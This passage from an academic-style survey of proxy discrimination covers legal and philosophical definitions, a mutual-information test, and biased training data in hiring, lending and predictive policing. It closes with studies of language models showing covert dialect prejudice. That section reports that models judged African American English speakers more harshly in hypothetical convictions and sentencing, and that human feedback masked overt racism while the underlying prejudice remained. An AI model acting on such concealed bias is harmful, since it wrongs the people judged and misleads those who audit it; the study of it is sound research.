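Johnson does not require any present correlation between *P* and *S*, and calls the focus on correlation "a red herring". Suppose a formerly redlined district now has the same racial mix as the rest of its city, but its houses are still worth less because banks refused for decades to finance repairs. On this account, a lender that avoids the district because of its house prices would seem to be using a proxy for race. Many people would find that hard to accept, since the lender's policy no longer affects Black residents more than White ones.

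Hellman's counterexample is a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. They would want to share their experiences even in a society that had never discriminated against them, so past discrimination probably does not explain who joins. But an insurer that charges members of the group more seems to be evading the ban on using genetic information.

The account may also count too many variables as proxies. Past discrimination helps explain who is poor in the United States, so income would be a proxy for race. Lenders have an obvious reason to ask what borrowers earn, so this is a problem if the term "proxy" is supposed to single out suspicious variables.

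### The intentional account

A third account comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts et al. v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked veterans who passed a civil service examination above almost all other candidates. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, had the second-highest score for a job with the state's dental board. She ranked sixth, behind five male veterans, and the job went to a veteran with a lower score. Women made up 1.8 per cent of the state's veterans.

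The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. It agreed that the legislature must have foreseen the effect on women, but it held that a policy has a discriminatory purpose only if lawmakers chose it at least partly "because of," and not merely "in spite of," its adverse effects. The Court saw no sign of this, because the preference had always been open to women who had served, and many men were not veterans and lost out too. Hellman derives from this ruling the theory that *P* is a proxy for *S* only if someone chose *P* because of its correlation with *S*.

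Deliberate redlining fits this theory well. After legislators banned racial discrimination in lending and insurance, many firms avoided Black neighbourhoods to limit their number of Black customers. Few people would deny that these firms used location as a proxy for race.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Feeney*, argued that intent is hard to prove because lawmakers often have several motives and reliable evidence of them is rare. He thought that when a law's effects are so lopsided and predictable, the state should have to prove that sex played no part. He also noted that until 1971 the preference had not applied to jobs "especially calling for women", which left women in low-grade clerical work while men took the better posts.

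The account also implies that machine learning rarely involves proxies, because a model has no intentions. Unless a person tells the model to find a substitute for race, the bank in Hellman's redlining case is not using a proxy, and neither is the insurer that charges members of the support group more.

The historical account classifies the veterans' preference differently from the other two. Massachusetts wanted to reward military service, and veteran status serves that aim equally well for men and women, so it is not a proxy for sex under Prince and Schwarcz's definition. It probably is one under Johnson's, because federal law limited women to 2 per cent of enlisted personnel from 1948 to 1967, and women also had to meet stricter entry requirements. The Court acknowledged that these policies may have been discriminatory but said their history was "not on trial". It attributed the shortage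 of women veterans largely to the draft, which had never applied to women.

| Case | Statistical account | Historical account | Intentional account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support group, as a proxy for genetic risk | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Unintended redlining, as a proxy for race | Only on the looser reading | Yes | No |
| Veterans' preference, as a proxy for sex | No | Probably | No |

### Treating a proxy as if it were the attribute

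People use the word "proxy" for all of these relationships, and Hellman sees no way to show that one of them is the real one. It is more useful to ask what to do about a feature. Hellman recommends using "*P* is a proxy for *S*" to mean that people should treat a decision based on *P* as if it were based on *S*. Such a decision needs a strong justification, but it is not always wrong.

Whether to treat one thing as another depends on the purpose. In Hellman's example, a club member named Sarah signs a form letting Paul vote on her behalf. Paul is her proxy whether or not their opinions correlate. If the rules instead let the club's president choose who votes in Sarah's place, that person would be her proxy in name only, because a vote is supposed to express the voter's own will. Similarly, whether a feature is a proxy in a discrimination case depends on what discrimination is and why the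 law protects attributes such as race.

If the "because" in Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination refers to the decision-maker's reasons, only the intentional account can be right. If it refers to causes, all three accounts remain possible, since each describes a way *S* can influence a decision through *P*.

Hellman prefers a causal account, and thinks the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on these grounds is especially likely to demean them. A feature is then a proxy if relying on it sends a similar message. In Hellman's example, a hiring model marks down graduates of Wellesley, a well-known women's college. Rejecting them expresses much the same thing as rejecting women, so attending Wellesley is a proxy for sex. Postcode is a less certain case, but it is plausibly a proxy for race because people know about redlining, which gives refusals by postcode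 a racial meaning. This reasoning depends on public awareness of the history, rather than on the history itself, as Johnson's does.

On this view, a feature chosen deliberately for its link with race is not always a proxy for race in the relevant sense. Suppose a university favours applicants whose parents did not graduate, in order to admit more Black and Latino students. Hellman thinks this preference is much less likely to demean anyone than a racial one, so it is not a proxy. The US attorney general took a different position in July 2025, advising that neutral criteria that act as proxies are illegal if an institution adopts them to favour or disfavour a race.

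People who disagree with Hellman about why race is protected will reach different conclusions about which variables count as proxies. Someone who thinks, like Lippert-Rasmussen, that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does would ask whether relying on *P* does similar harm. On that view, membership in the support group is a strong candidate for a proxy, because people with a genetic disease pay more for insurance whichever feature the model uses.

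One advantage of Hellman's approach is that the boundaries of a protected attribute matter less. If an employer refuses to hire wheelchair users, a court need not decide whether using a wheelchair is a proxy for disability or part of what disability is, because it would treat the refusal the same way in either case. The boundaries of race are especially unclear. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* describes how federal judges in the 1920s considered caste, ancestry, religion and birthplace when deciding whether Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant who had served in the US military, was White and could become a citizen. The statistical account requires a clean separation between race and its proxies, which a statistician cannot make if officials used such features to assign people to races.

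An obvious objection is that "treat it as if it were *S*" does not answer Johnson's question of what makes a feature about a protected group. People also usually argue that postcode should be treated like race because it is a proxy for race. If being a proxy just means deserving that treatment, the argument is circular. Hellman can reply that the reason for the treatment comes from a theory of why race is protected, but that still does not answer Johnson's descriptive question.

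Hellman doubts that Johnson has explained what makes a feature a proxy either. Johnson tests definitions on examples and assumes that if a case "feels morally dubious", the feature probably has a significant connection to the protected group. Hellman suspects that these reactions are really judgements about which features to treat like race or sex.

Hellman allows that Johnson may have a reply. One is that moral reactions can be evidence of a relationship without being part of it, just as pain can help a doctor find a fracture. This fits with Johnson's description of the method as a fallible heuristic. Suppose that a charity opens clinics in formerly redlined postcodes because people there are in worse health. Past discrimination explains whom it helps, so postcode is a proxy for race under Johnson's definition. Whether the charity should have to justify itself as if it had chosen patients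 by race is a separate question. The two questions can have different answers, which suggests that Johnson's question about what counts as a proxy is a real one, though it does not show that Johnson's answer is correct.

### A legal limit on mutual information

Courts cannot wait for philosophers to agree. Swisher (2026), in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, proposes a numerical test of how much a model's decisions reveal about a protected attribute. The test uses mutual information, which measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. For a protected attribute *X* and a decision *Y*,

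I(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) × log₂[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*))], summed over all combinations of *x* and *y*.

The result is zero only if the decision reveals nothing about the attribute. In the postcode example, where the firm selected 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, selected members of A and rejected members of B each make up 40 per cent of all applicants, and the other two combinations make up 10 per cent each. If selection were unrelated to group, every combination would make up 25 per cent. The mutual information is therefore

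2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.25) = 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278 bits.

Swisher suggests that the law might presume proxy discrimination when a model's output gives more than 0.1 bits of information about a protected attribute, or removes more than 10 per cent of the total uncertainty about it. An organisation whose model exceeded either limit would have to show a compelling interest and prove that no less discriminatory design would serve that interest. Because the test applies to the model's output, nobody would have to work out which of a hundred features was the proxy.

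Unintended redlining exceeds the limit if the city is segregated enough. A bank that lends to everyone in an area that is 80 per cent White and to nobody in an equally large area that is 80 per cent Black would again score 0.278 bits. The veterans' preference exceeds the limit too. According to Marshall's dissent, 47 per cent of men over 18 in Massachusetts were veterans, compared with 0.8 per cent of women. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, veteran status carries 0.26 bits of information about sex, so the preference would be presumptively discriminatory even though the Supreme Court upheld it.

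For the support group, the two versions of the limit can give different results. Suppose that 1 per cent of an insurer's customers carry a disease gene, that a fifth of carriers and one in a thousand other customers belong to the group, and that the model charges only members a higher price. The mutual information between the higher price and the gene is 0.011 bits. It could never reach 0.1 bits, because the uncertainty about such a rare trait is only 0.08 bits. But as a share of that uncertainty it is 13 per cent, which is over the limit. If only a tenth of carriers belonged to the group, the share would be 6 per cent and the insurer would pass, even though it would be getting around the ban in the same way.

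Mutual information also doesn't show why a decision is related to an attribute. A model that selected people only on accurately measured ability would exceed the limit if ability differed enough between groups. Prince and Schwarcz would call that disparate impact, not proxy discrimination. Swisher would treat such a model as suspect at first but let the organisation defend it.

The limit of 0.1 bits is also lenient when an organisation selects few people. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for 20 jobs and only men are hired, the mutual information is 0.010 bits, a tenth of the limit. The 80 per cent rule would flag this result because the women's selection rate is zero. Expressing the limit as a percentage of the uncertainty about an applicant's sex makes no difference here, because that uncertainty is one bit.

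Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* favours comparing a decision tool with the available alternatives to see whether any would be less closely tied to the protected attribute. Under this test, a firm that hired only men could fail even with a score of 0.010 bits, if a workable alternative would have brought the score closer to zero.

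## Records of past decisions as training data

The amount of harm a proxy feature does depends on the records the model learns from. Organisations often train models on records they kept for another purpose, such as collecting debts or following up crimes. These records may contain biased decisions, which the model then copies, and they may lack outcomes for the people the organisation turned away. Once the model is in use, its outputs can also affect what goes into later records.

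### An admissions program that imitated its selectors

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London received about 2,000 applications a year for 150 places. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes how Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a computer program to choose candidates for interview, wanting to save work and hoping to make selection more consistent. Franglen studied how the selection panel made its choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95 per cent with the panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was making all the initial selections.

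The panel's gradings served the same purpose as labels, although this was not machine learning, because a person worked out the rules. The application form did not mention race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and people from ethnic minorities had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic merits.

In December 1986, two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which had powers under Britain's Race Relations Act. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school interviewed about a quarter of its applicants and turned away the other 1,500, so those 60 would have been about 4 per cent of the people it rejected at that stage. According to Hansard (1988), the official record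 of the British Parliament, the school accepted that the allegations were proven and revised its admissions procedures.

The editorial argues that the program only reproduced the selectors' existing bias. The close match with the panel's decisions supports this but doesn't prove it, because the program could have agreed with the panel about most candidates and still been harsher on women in borderline cases. The program also applied the same rules to everybody, whereas inconsistent human selection might have given some applicants a fair-minded selector.

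St George's nevertheless admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most other London medical schools. At St George's, 12 per cent of students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. Nobody knew what share of each school's applicants came from minorities, so these figures do not show that St George's discriminated less. The commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form so that schools could find out.

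### Amazon's abandoned CV tool

Amazon's attempt to automate CV screening is more recent but poorly documented. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), the main account, is a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources who knew the project. Starting in 2014, a team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models learned from CVs sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

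By 2015 Amazon had realised that its models' ratings of candidates for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave higher ratings to CVs with verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon removed the effect of some terms but could not rule out that others would replace them, and it had disbanded the team working on the models by early 2017.

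Dastin does not report what the labels were, so it is unclear whether the models copied biased decisions. A mostly male pool of applicants does not by itself teach a model to prefer men. If Amazon had hired the same percentage of its male and female applicants, the word "women's" would not have helped to predict who got a job. If the models instead scored CVs by their similarity to those of past applicants or staff, they could have marked down a CV for an unusual word even if every past decision had been fair.

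The report also gives no figures for the size of the penalty. Apart from this penalty, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. It is unknown whether the tool kept any woman from getting a job.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

A bank can avoid copying its loan officers' decisions by training a model on repayment instead of approval. But it only finds out whether people repay if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

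In an invented example, 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans. They all have the same recorded income and credit history, and 700 in each group would repay. The loan officers meet the applicants and can partly judge who is reliable, but they are stricter with group B.

| | Approved | Approved and repaid | Rejected | Rejected but would have repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
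| Group A | 800 | 640 (80%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Group B | 400 | 380 (95%) | 600 | 320 (53%) |

The bank never sees the last column. If the model's features reveal an applicant's group, a model trained to predict approval will give group A a score of 0.80 and group B a score of 0.40. A model trained to predict repayment will give group A 0.80 and group B 0.95, because the officers approved only the safest applicants in group B. The correct score for both groups is 0.70.

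Missing outcomes can therefore make a group that suffered discrimination look safer than it is. They can also make it look riskier than it is. If the officers had chosen the 400 people in group B at random, 280 of them would have repaid, and group B would have scored 0.70, below group A's 0.80.

Auditors have the same difficulty. The officers approved 91 per cent of the reliable people in group A (640 of 700) and 54 per cent of those in group B (380 of 700), but the bank cannot calculate these rates without knowing whom it wrongly rejected. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls measuring disparity only among accepted people a naive approach. At this bank, that approach would give both groups a true positive rate of 100 per cent.

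Testing lending models on approved borrowers can also misrepresent their accuracy and fairness for the full population of applicants, according to research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

### Methods for inferring the missing outcomes

Without further assumptions, the bank's files show only that group B's repayment rate would be between 38 per cent, if none of the rejected people would have repaid, and 98 per cent, if all of them would have. Lenders call the attempt to estimate these missing outcomes reject inference. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main methods.

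The simplest is to train a model on approved borrowers and apply it to the rejected ones. This assumes that approval is unrelated to repayment among people with the same features:

P(approved | *X*, *Y*) = P(approved | *X*), where *X* is the features and *Y* is repayment.

The assumption is reasonable if the bank always followed a scorecard that used only those features. It fails if officers overruled the scorecard for reasons they did not record. In the example, the assumption implies that 95 per cent of the rejected people in group B would have repaid, when the true figure is 53 per cent.

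Reweighting makes the same assumption. It gives more weight in training to approved borrowers who resemble the people the bank rejected, but it cannot supply information about kinds of applicants the bank never approved.

In parcelling, an analyst sorts rejected applicants into bands by score and assumes that they default more often than approved borrowers in the same band. The method works if the analyst guesses the difference correctly. Rejected people in group A default 3.5 times as often as approved ones (70 per cent against 20). If the analyst applied this multiple to group B, the estimated repayment rate would be correct for group A, at 70 per cent, but wrong for group B, at 87.5 per cent. An adjustment that ignores how officers treated each group can therefore leave a disparity in place.

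The economist James Heckman's 1979 method models approval and repayment together to allow for unrecorded factors that affect both. The usual version for yes-or-no outcomes assumes that the unexplained part of each follows a normal distribution.

Another approach uses a "shadow variable", a characteristic that predicts repayment but did not influence approval among people with the same repayment outcome and other features. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, explains that lenders are unlikely to have one because a bank will use any characteristic that helps it predict repayment, and that characteristic then influences approval. Bücker found no usable shadow variable in a published credit study or in a second, much larger application.

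A lender can get direct evidence by approving some applicants at random, though more borrowers will then default. Kozodoi and colleagues had data from a lender that did this, so they could test reject inference on people who represented all applicants. They found that it had only modest potential to improve the models, and that correcting the evaluation was more useful. Their correction gives rejected applicants simulated outcomes, based on prior estimates of how many would default, and calculates a model's performance on approved and rejected people together. Using it to decide how many applicants to accept raised profits by about 8 per cent.

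Courts cannot release defendants at random, but chance sometimes decides which judge hears a case. If judges see similar mixes of defendants but some release far more than others, the lenient judges' cases show what would have happened if stricter judges had released more people. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) used the near-random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. The corrected algorithms eliminated discrimination, which the paper defines by comparing people with the same potential outcomes, and predicted more accurately. A bank could use this approach only if it assigned applicants to loan officers nearly at random.

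### How a feedback loop works

Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes will happen so that police can patrol there. Officers record the crimes they discover on patrol, and the software uses these records for its next forecasts. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this process with a simple mathematical model.

One officer aims to divide patrols between two neighbourhoods, A and B, in proportion to crime. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each recorded crime in B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the corresponding neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn.

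If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles, but not necessarily at half. The final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 60 red balls and 40 black ones, it would average 60 per cent and usually fall between 50 and 70. The police would never learn that the neighbourhoods are alike, because they would keep finding more crime where they patrol more often.

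Now suppose that a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11 per cent chance in B. If *x* is the share of red balls, the probability that the next new ball is red is

0.10*x* / (0.10*x* + 0.11(1 − *x*)).

When *x* is 0.5, this probability is 0.476, which is also A's true share of crime (10/21). But when *x* has fallen to 0.476, the probability is 0.452. It is always lower than *x*, so *x* keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run every patrol goes to B.

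Reaching the long-run result can take an extremely long time. With these rates, the number of red balls grows roughly in line with the number of black balls raised to the power 10/11. If the two colours started equal, the black balls would have to increase about 100-billion-fold before they outnumbered the red ones by ten to one. This happens much faster if the crime rates differ more or if the software discards old records. In simulations of two Oakland neighbourhoods, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. The neighbourhood with 56.7 per cent of the crime ended up with all the patrols.

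Residents also report crimes, including in places where no officer is on patrol, and these reports weaken the loop. If reports and patrols both reflect true crime rates, A's long-run share of patrols is

*x* = (1 + *κ*)/2 − √[((1 + *κ*)/2)² − *λκ*].

Here *λ* is A's true share of crime. The numerator of *κ* is the weight of reported crimes times the sum of the two crime rates, and the denominator is the weight of discovered crimes times the difference between the rates. In the example with equal weights, *κ* is (0.5 × 0.21) / (0.5 × 0.01) = 21, and *x* is 11 − √111, or 46.4 per cent, which is close to A's true share of 47.6 per cent.

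Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that leaves the software unchanged. If police go to A on 90 per cent of days, they would discard 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in B. New records then enter the data in proportion to the true crime rates. The correction may fail if officers discover a larger share of crimes in one neighbourhood than in the other, or if residents of one are less willing to call the police.

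### Tests on police records and real patrols

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) had already shown how such a loop might develop in Oakland, California. They first estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug users were spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

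They then applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading supplier of the software, to police records of drug crimes to produce forecasts for every day of 2011. Police following the forecasts would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was similar. The forecasts had not yet influenced the records, so this disparity came entirely from the original data.

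To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac increased the number of crimes by 20 per cent wherever the algorithm sent police, and included the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The extra crimes widened the gap between the predicted crime rates of targeted and other areas. The 20 per cent increase was an assumption, so the simulation shows only what would happen if patrols uncovered that much more crime.

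Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the study used drug crime because health surveys provide an independent measure of it. Lum added that records of other crimes would also be skewed, because communities differ in how much they report.

The difference still matters for the feedback loop, because where officers patrol affects records of drug crime more than records of burglary and car theft. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined a trial in Los Angeles that used reported burglaries and car crime. Each day, officers received a map of target areas from either the algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random, and did not know which they had.

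The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the target areas and days when analysts did. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher. Brantingham and Mohler, who were founders of PredPol, acknowledge that the trial cannot show whether arrests were biased on both kinds of day. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial also did not examine where police would concentrate after long use of the software.

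Later, journalists obtained forecasts from actual deployments. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) analysed more than 5.9 million PredPol forecasts and found persistent differences in race and income between targeted neighbourhoods and others. These disparities in where the software sent police do not show whether the cause was feedback, skewed records or real differences in crime.

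Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) provides more direct evidence on feedback, from an American jurisdiction of over a million people. In November 2019, the police there added burglaries of homes and businesses to the crimes PredPol used to choose patrol areas. The software kept calculating the old areas but did not show them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare areas officers were told to patrol with similar areas that never appeared on their maps.

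Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target areas, while recorded traffic offences appeared to rise. Whether the loop corrects or reinforces itself therefore depends on the type of crime. If patrols deter car theft, fewer thefts enter the records and the forecast for that area should fall. If patrols uncover traffic offences, a model trained on those offences will send officers back. This jurisdiction's forecasts used car theft, robbery, assault and similar crimes, so its loop should have tended to correct itself. Racial disparities in arrests still grew, because arrests of White people for serious violent crime fell and arrests of Black people for traffic offences appeared to rise.

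Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive software with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers to places with high past crime. Both produced feedback loops. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some versions the loop sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods. Historical discrimination against a group therefore does not determine whether a loop in a particular city will send too many officers to that group's neighbourhoods.

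According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz and Oakland banned predictive policing.

### Hiring systems in use

Researchers rarely have access to the decisions of commercial hiring software, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that asks applicants to play online games and recommends some of them based on how they play. An algorithmic monoculture exists when many organisations rely on the same or similar algorithms.

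Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White applicants, which satisfies the 80 per cent rule. But in 10.6 per cent of the individual positions with enough data, the selection rate for Black applicants failed the rule, and the difference was statistically significant. Black applicants sent a quarter of their applications to these positions. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3 per cent of positions and 15 per cent of applications.

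Pymetrics did not train its models on employers' decisions about applicants. For each job, it used the game results of at least 50 current employees as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. Past hiring helped determine who those employees were, so earlier discrimination could have affected the models indirectly. But pymetrics also tried to remove group differences from each model, and Bommasani and colleagues did not test what caused the disparities that remained. They had no independent measure of who could do the jobs well.

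They also found that 4 per cent of people who applied for ten positions received no recommendation for any of them, which is more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. For comparison, they used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies, and the rejections did look independent. But the researchers had designed those applications to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ, so some of the people whom pymetrics rejected everywhere may have been poor candidates for all ten jobs.

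*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) notes that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, a monoculture leaves as many people without work as a variety of algorithms would, although probably different people. But a monoculture may still make hiring records less informative. When employers judge applicants differently, a good worker whom one firm rejects may get a job at another, and the record of that job can show that the first firm was wrong. If every firm uses similar models and rejects the same person, no employer will have a record of how well that person would have done the job.

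## Human-written text as training data for language models

Language models learn from books, articles, web pages and posts that people have written, a far larger record than any hiring file or crime log. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a computer adjusts the model until it gives a high probability to the word that comes next in each passage. The words so far are the features and the next word is the label, so nobody has to label anything by hand. The model also learns whatever associations the text contains.

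### From word counts to probabilities

Suppose a small collection of text contains 100 sentences that begin "The nurse said that" and 100 that begin "The engineer said that", and in each one the next word is either "she" or "he".

| Opening | Followed by "she" | Followed by "he" |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 80 | 20 |
| The engineer said that | 15 | 85 |

The usual penalty for a prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the model gives "she" a probability of *p* after the nurse opening, its average penalty is

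−0.8 × ln *p* − 0.2 × ln(1 − *p*).

The penalty is lowest when *p* is 0.8, the share of "she" in the text. It is then 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that treats the two words as equally likely. Pretraining therefore pushes the model to reproduce the imbalance. If the finished model always writes the most probable word, the imbalance grows, because the model will write "she" every time.

Counting works only for short phrases, since most longer passages occur only once. A language model instead represents each word as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and training tends to give similar vectors to words that appear near similar words. The model can then apply associations to sentences that are not in its training text. If "she" often follows "nurse", and "midwife" appears among the same words as "nurse", the model may also favour "she" after "midwife", even if the text rarely has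 a pronoun there.

Frequencies in text can also differ from frequencies in life, because people mention what is unusual. Writers have more reason to specify "male nurse" than "female nurse". Someone counting those two phrases could conclude that most nurses are men, while a count of the pronouns used for nurses suggests the opposite.

### Word-association tests

The best-known early evidence comes from simple models that produce only word vectors. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) examined vectors trained on news articles. Such vectors can complete analogies by arithmetic. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The same steps turned "computer programmer" into "homemaker". Of 150 "he" and "she" analogies that the vectors produced, 29 were each judged to be a stereotype by at least half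 of the crowd workers who rated them.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a psychological test that times how quickly people pair words. Their version uses the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For a word *w*, a set *A* of pleasant words and a set *B* of unpleasant ones, the score is

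*s*(*w*) = average of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − average of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*.

A word's score is its average cosine with the pleasant words minus its average cosine with the unpleasant ones. If those averages were 0.30 and 0.10 for "rose", it would score 0.20. The test takes the difference between the average scores of two groups of words, such as flowers and insects, and divides it by the standard deviation of all the scores. To see whether chance could explain the result, the researchers reshuffled the words between the two groups and counted how often an equally large difference appeared.

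Caliskan and colleagues found that in word vectors trained on web text, flowers scored as more pleasant than insects, and names common among White Americans scored as more pleasant than names common among Black Americans. Women's names were closer to words about family, and men's names to words about careers. Across 50 occupations, those closer to female words tended to have a larger share of women in employment statistics, with a correlation of 0.90.

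### Matching a statistic or matching a prejudice

The link between nurses and women matches the workforce, where most nurses are women. No such fact makes one group's names more pleasant than another's, so that result can only reflect how people have written about the groups. Other associations are harder to classify. If text links Black people with crime, the link may match arrest statistics, but that doesn't show it is accurate, because arrests depend on policing as well as on offending.

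A high correlation doesn't show that a model has the right proportions. Suppose women make up 10, 50 and 90 per cent of the workers in three occupations, and a model's pronouns imply 1, 50 and 99 per cent. The correlation is exactly 1, although the model exaggerates both extremes.

Whether a model should rely on an accurate association depends on the task, because using it can be unfair. A translator who has to choose a pronoun for an unknown nurse has some reason to guess "she". But a recruiter choosing between two qualified nurses has no reason to mark down the man, since the share of men in nursing is no evidence of how well he does the job.

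### Dialect prejudice

A language model can treat groups differently without any mention of a group. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted an experiment from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be" and compared the probabilities that the model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". Because people who use different dialects often write about different things, they also tested 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect and found similar results.

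The study covered 12 versions of five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It compared their answers with surveys from 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012 in which Americans chose adjectives to describe African Americans. The models' associations with the dialect were closest to the 1933 answers and were even more negative. When the prompts named African Americans openly, the models' answers were much more favourable. GPT-4's top adjectives included "passionate" and "intelligent" for African Americans, but "suspicious" and "aggressive" for speakers of the dialect.

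Hofmann and colleagues also found that the models linked speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Cook, soldier and guard were among the jobs most associated with the dialect, and professor, psychologist and economist were among the least. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models returned a conviction 68.7 per cent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they returned a death sentence 27.7 per cent of the time for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English.

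The job results could partly reflect real inequality, since a model asked what someone "tends to be" is predicting something about the world. The adjectives are better evidence of prejudice, because no statistic justifies describing speakers of a dialect as dirty or stupid. Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether a general bias against dialects, or against any departure from standard English, explained the results, and found that neither did. A single feature of African American English, such as "finna" ("about to"), was enough to produce negative associations.

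To study the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5. Open prejudice fell, as the average favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.2 to 1.0 on a scale from −2 to 2. Covert prejudice showed no clear fall, since the average for speakers of the dialect went from −1.1 to −1.0, a change that chance could explain. The comparison is small, though, and the two models may have differed in more than human feedback.

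Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers know to look for open racism, so data filters and raters remove much of it, while prejudice against a dialect goes unnoticed. They conclude that human feedback teaches models to mask racism while the underlying prejudice remains. Their measurements show only that favourability rose when the prompts named African Americans and did not clearly change when dialect implied race.

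The filters may make the bias worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites findings that African American English makes up only 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training sets, and that filters remove it disproportionately. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the web also contains parodies of the dialect. If a filter discards ordinary posts by speakers of the dialect and keeps the parodies, the model learns about the dialect mainly from the parodies.

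### Dialect tests on newer models

The prejudice against the dialect has persisted. Törnberg tested 19 models, which rated texts in African American English as angrier and usually as more toxic, and also asked them about the writers. Every model was less likely to call a writer educated if the text was in African American English, with an average gap of 69 percentage points. Every model also rated these writers as less hireable, by 30 points on average, though the difference was statistically significant in only 14. Sixteen models rated them as less intelligent, with an average gap of 18 points across all 19. As with Hofmann's question about jobs, a model answering the hireability question might be predicting what prejudiced employers would do.

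The format of a test affects how much bias a model shows. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the people who wrote matched tweets, either separately or in pairs, and found more bias when they were rated in pairs. A recruiter who asks a model to rank candidates might therefore get more biased answers than one who asks it to score each candidate separately.

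Text written by models has a similar mixture of open approval and stereotype. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to write in the dialect used stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing, but in a more positive tone than real texts in the dialect. The models also used too few of its grammatical features.

### Hiring audits

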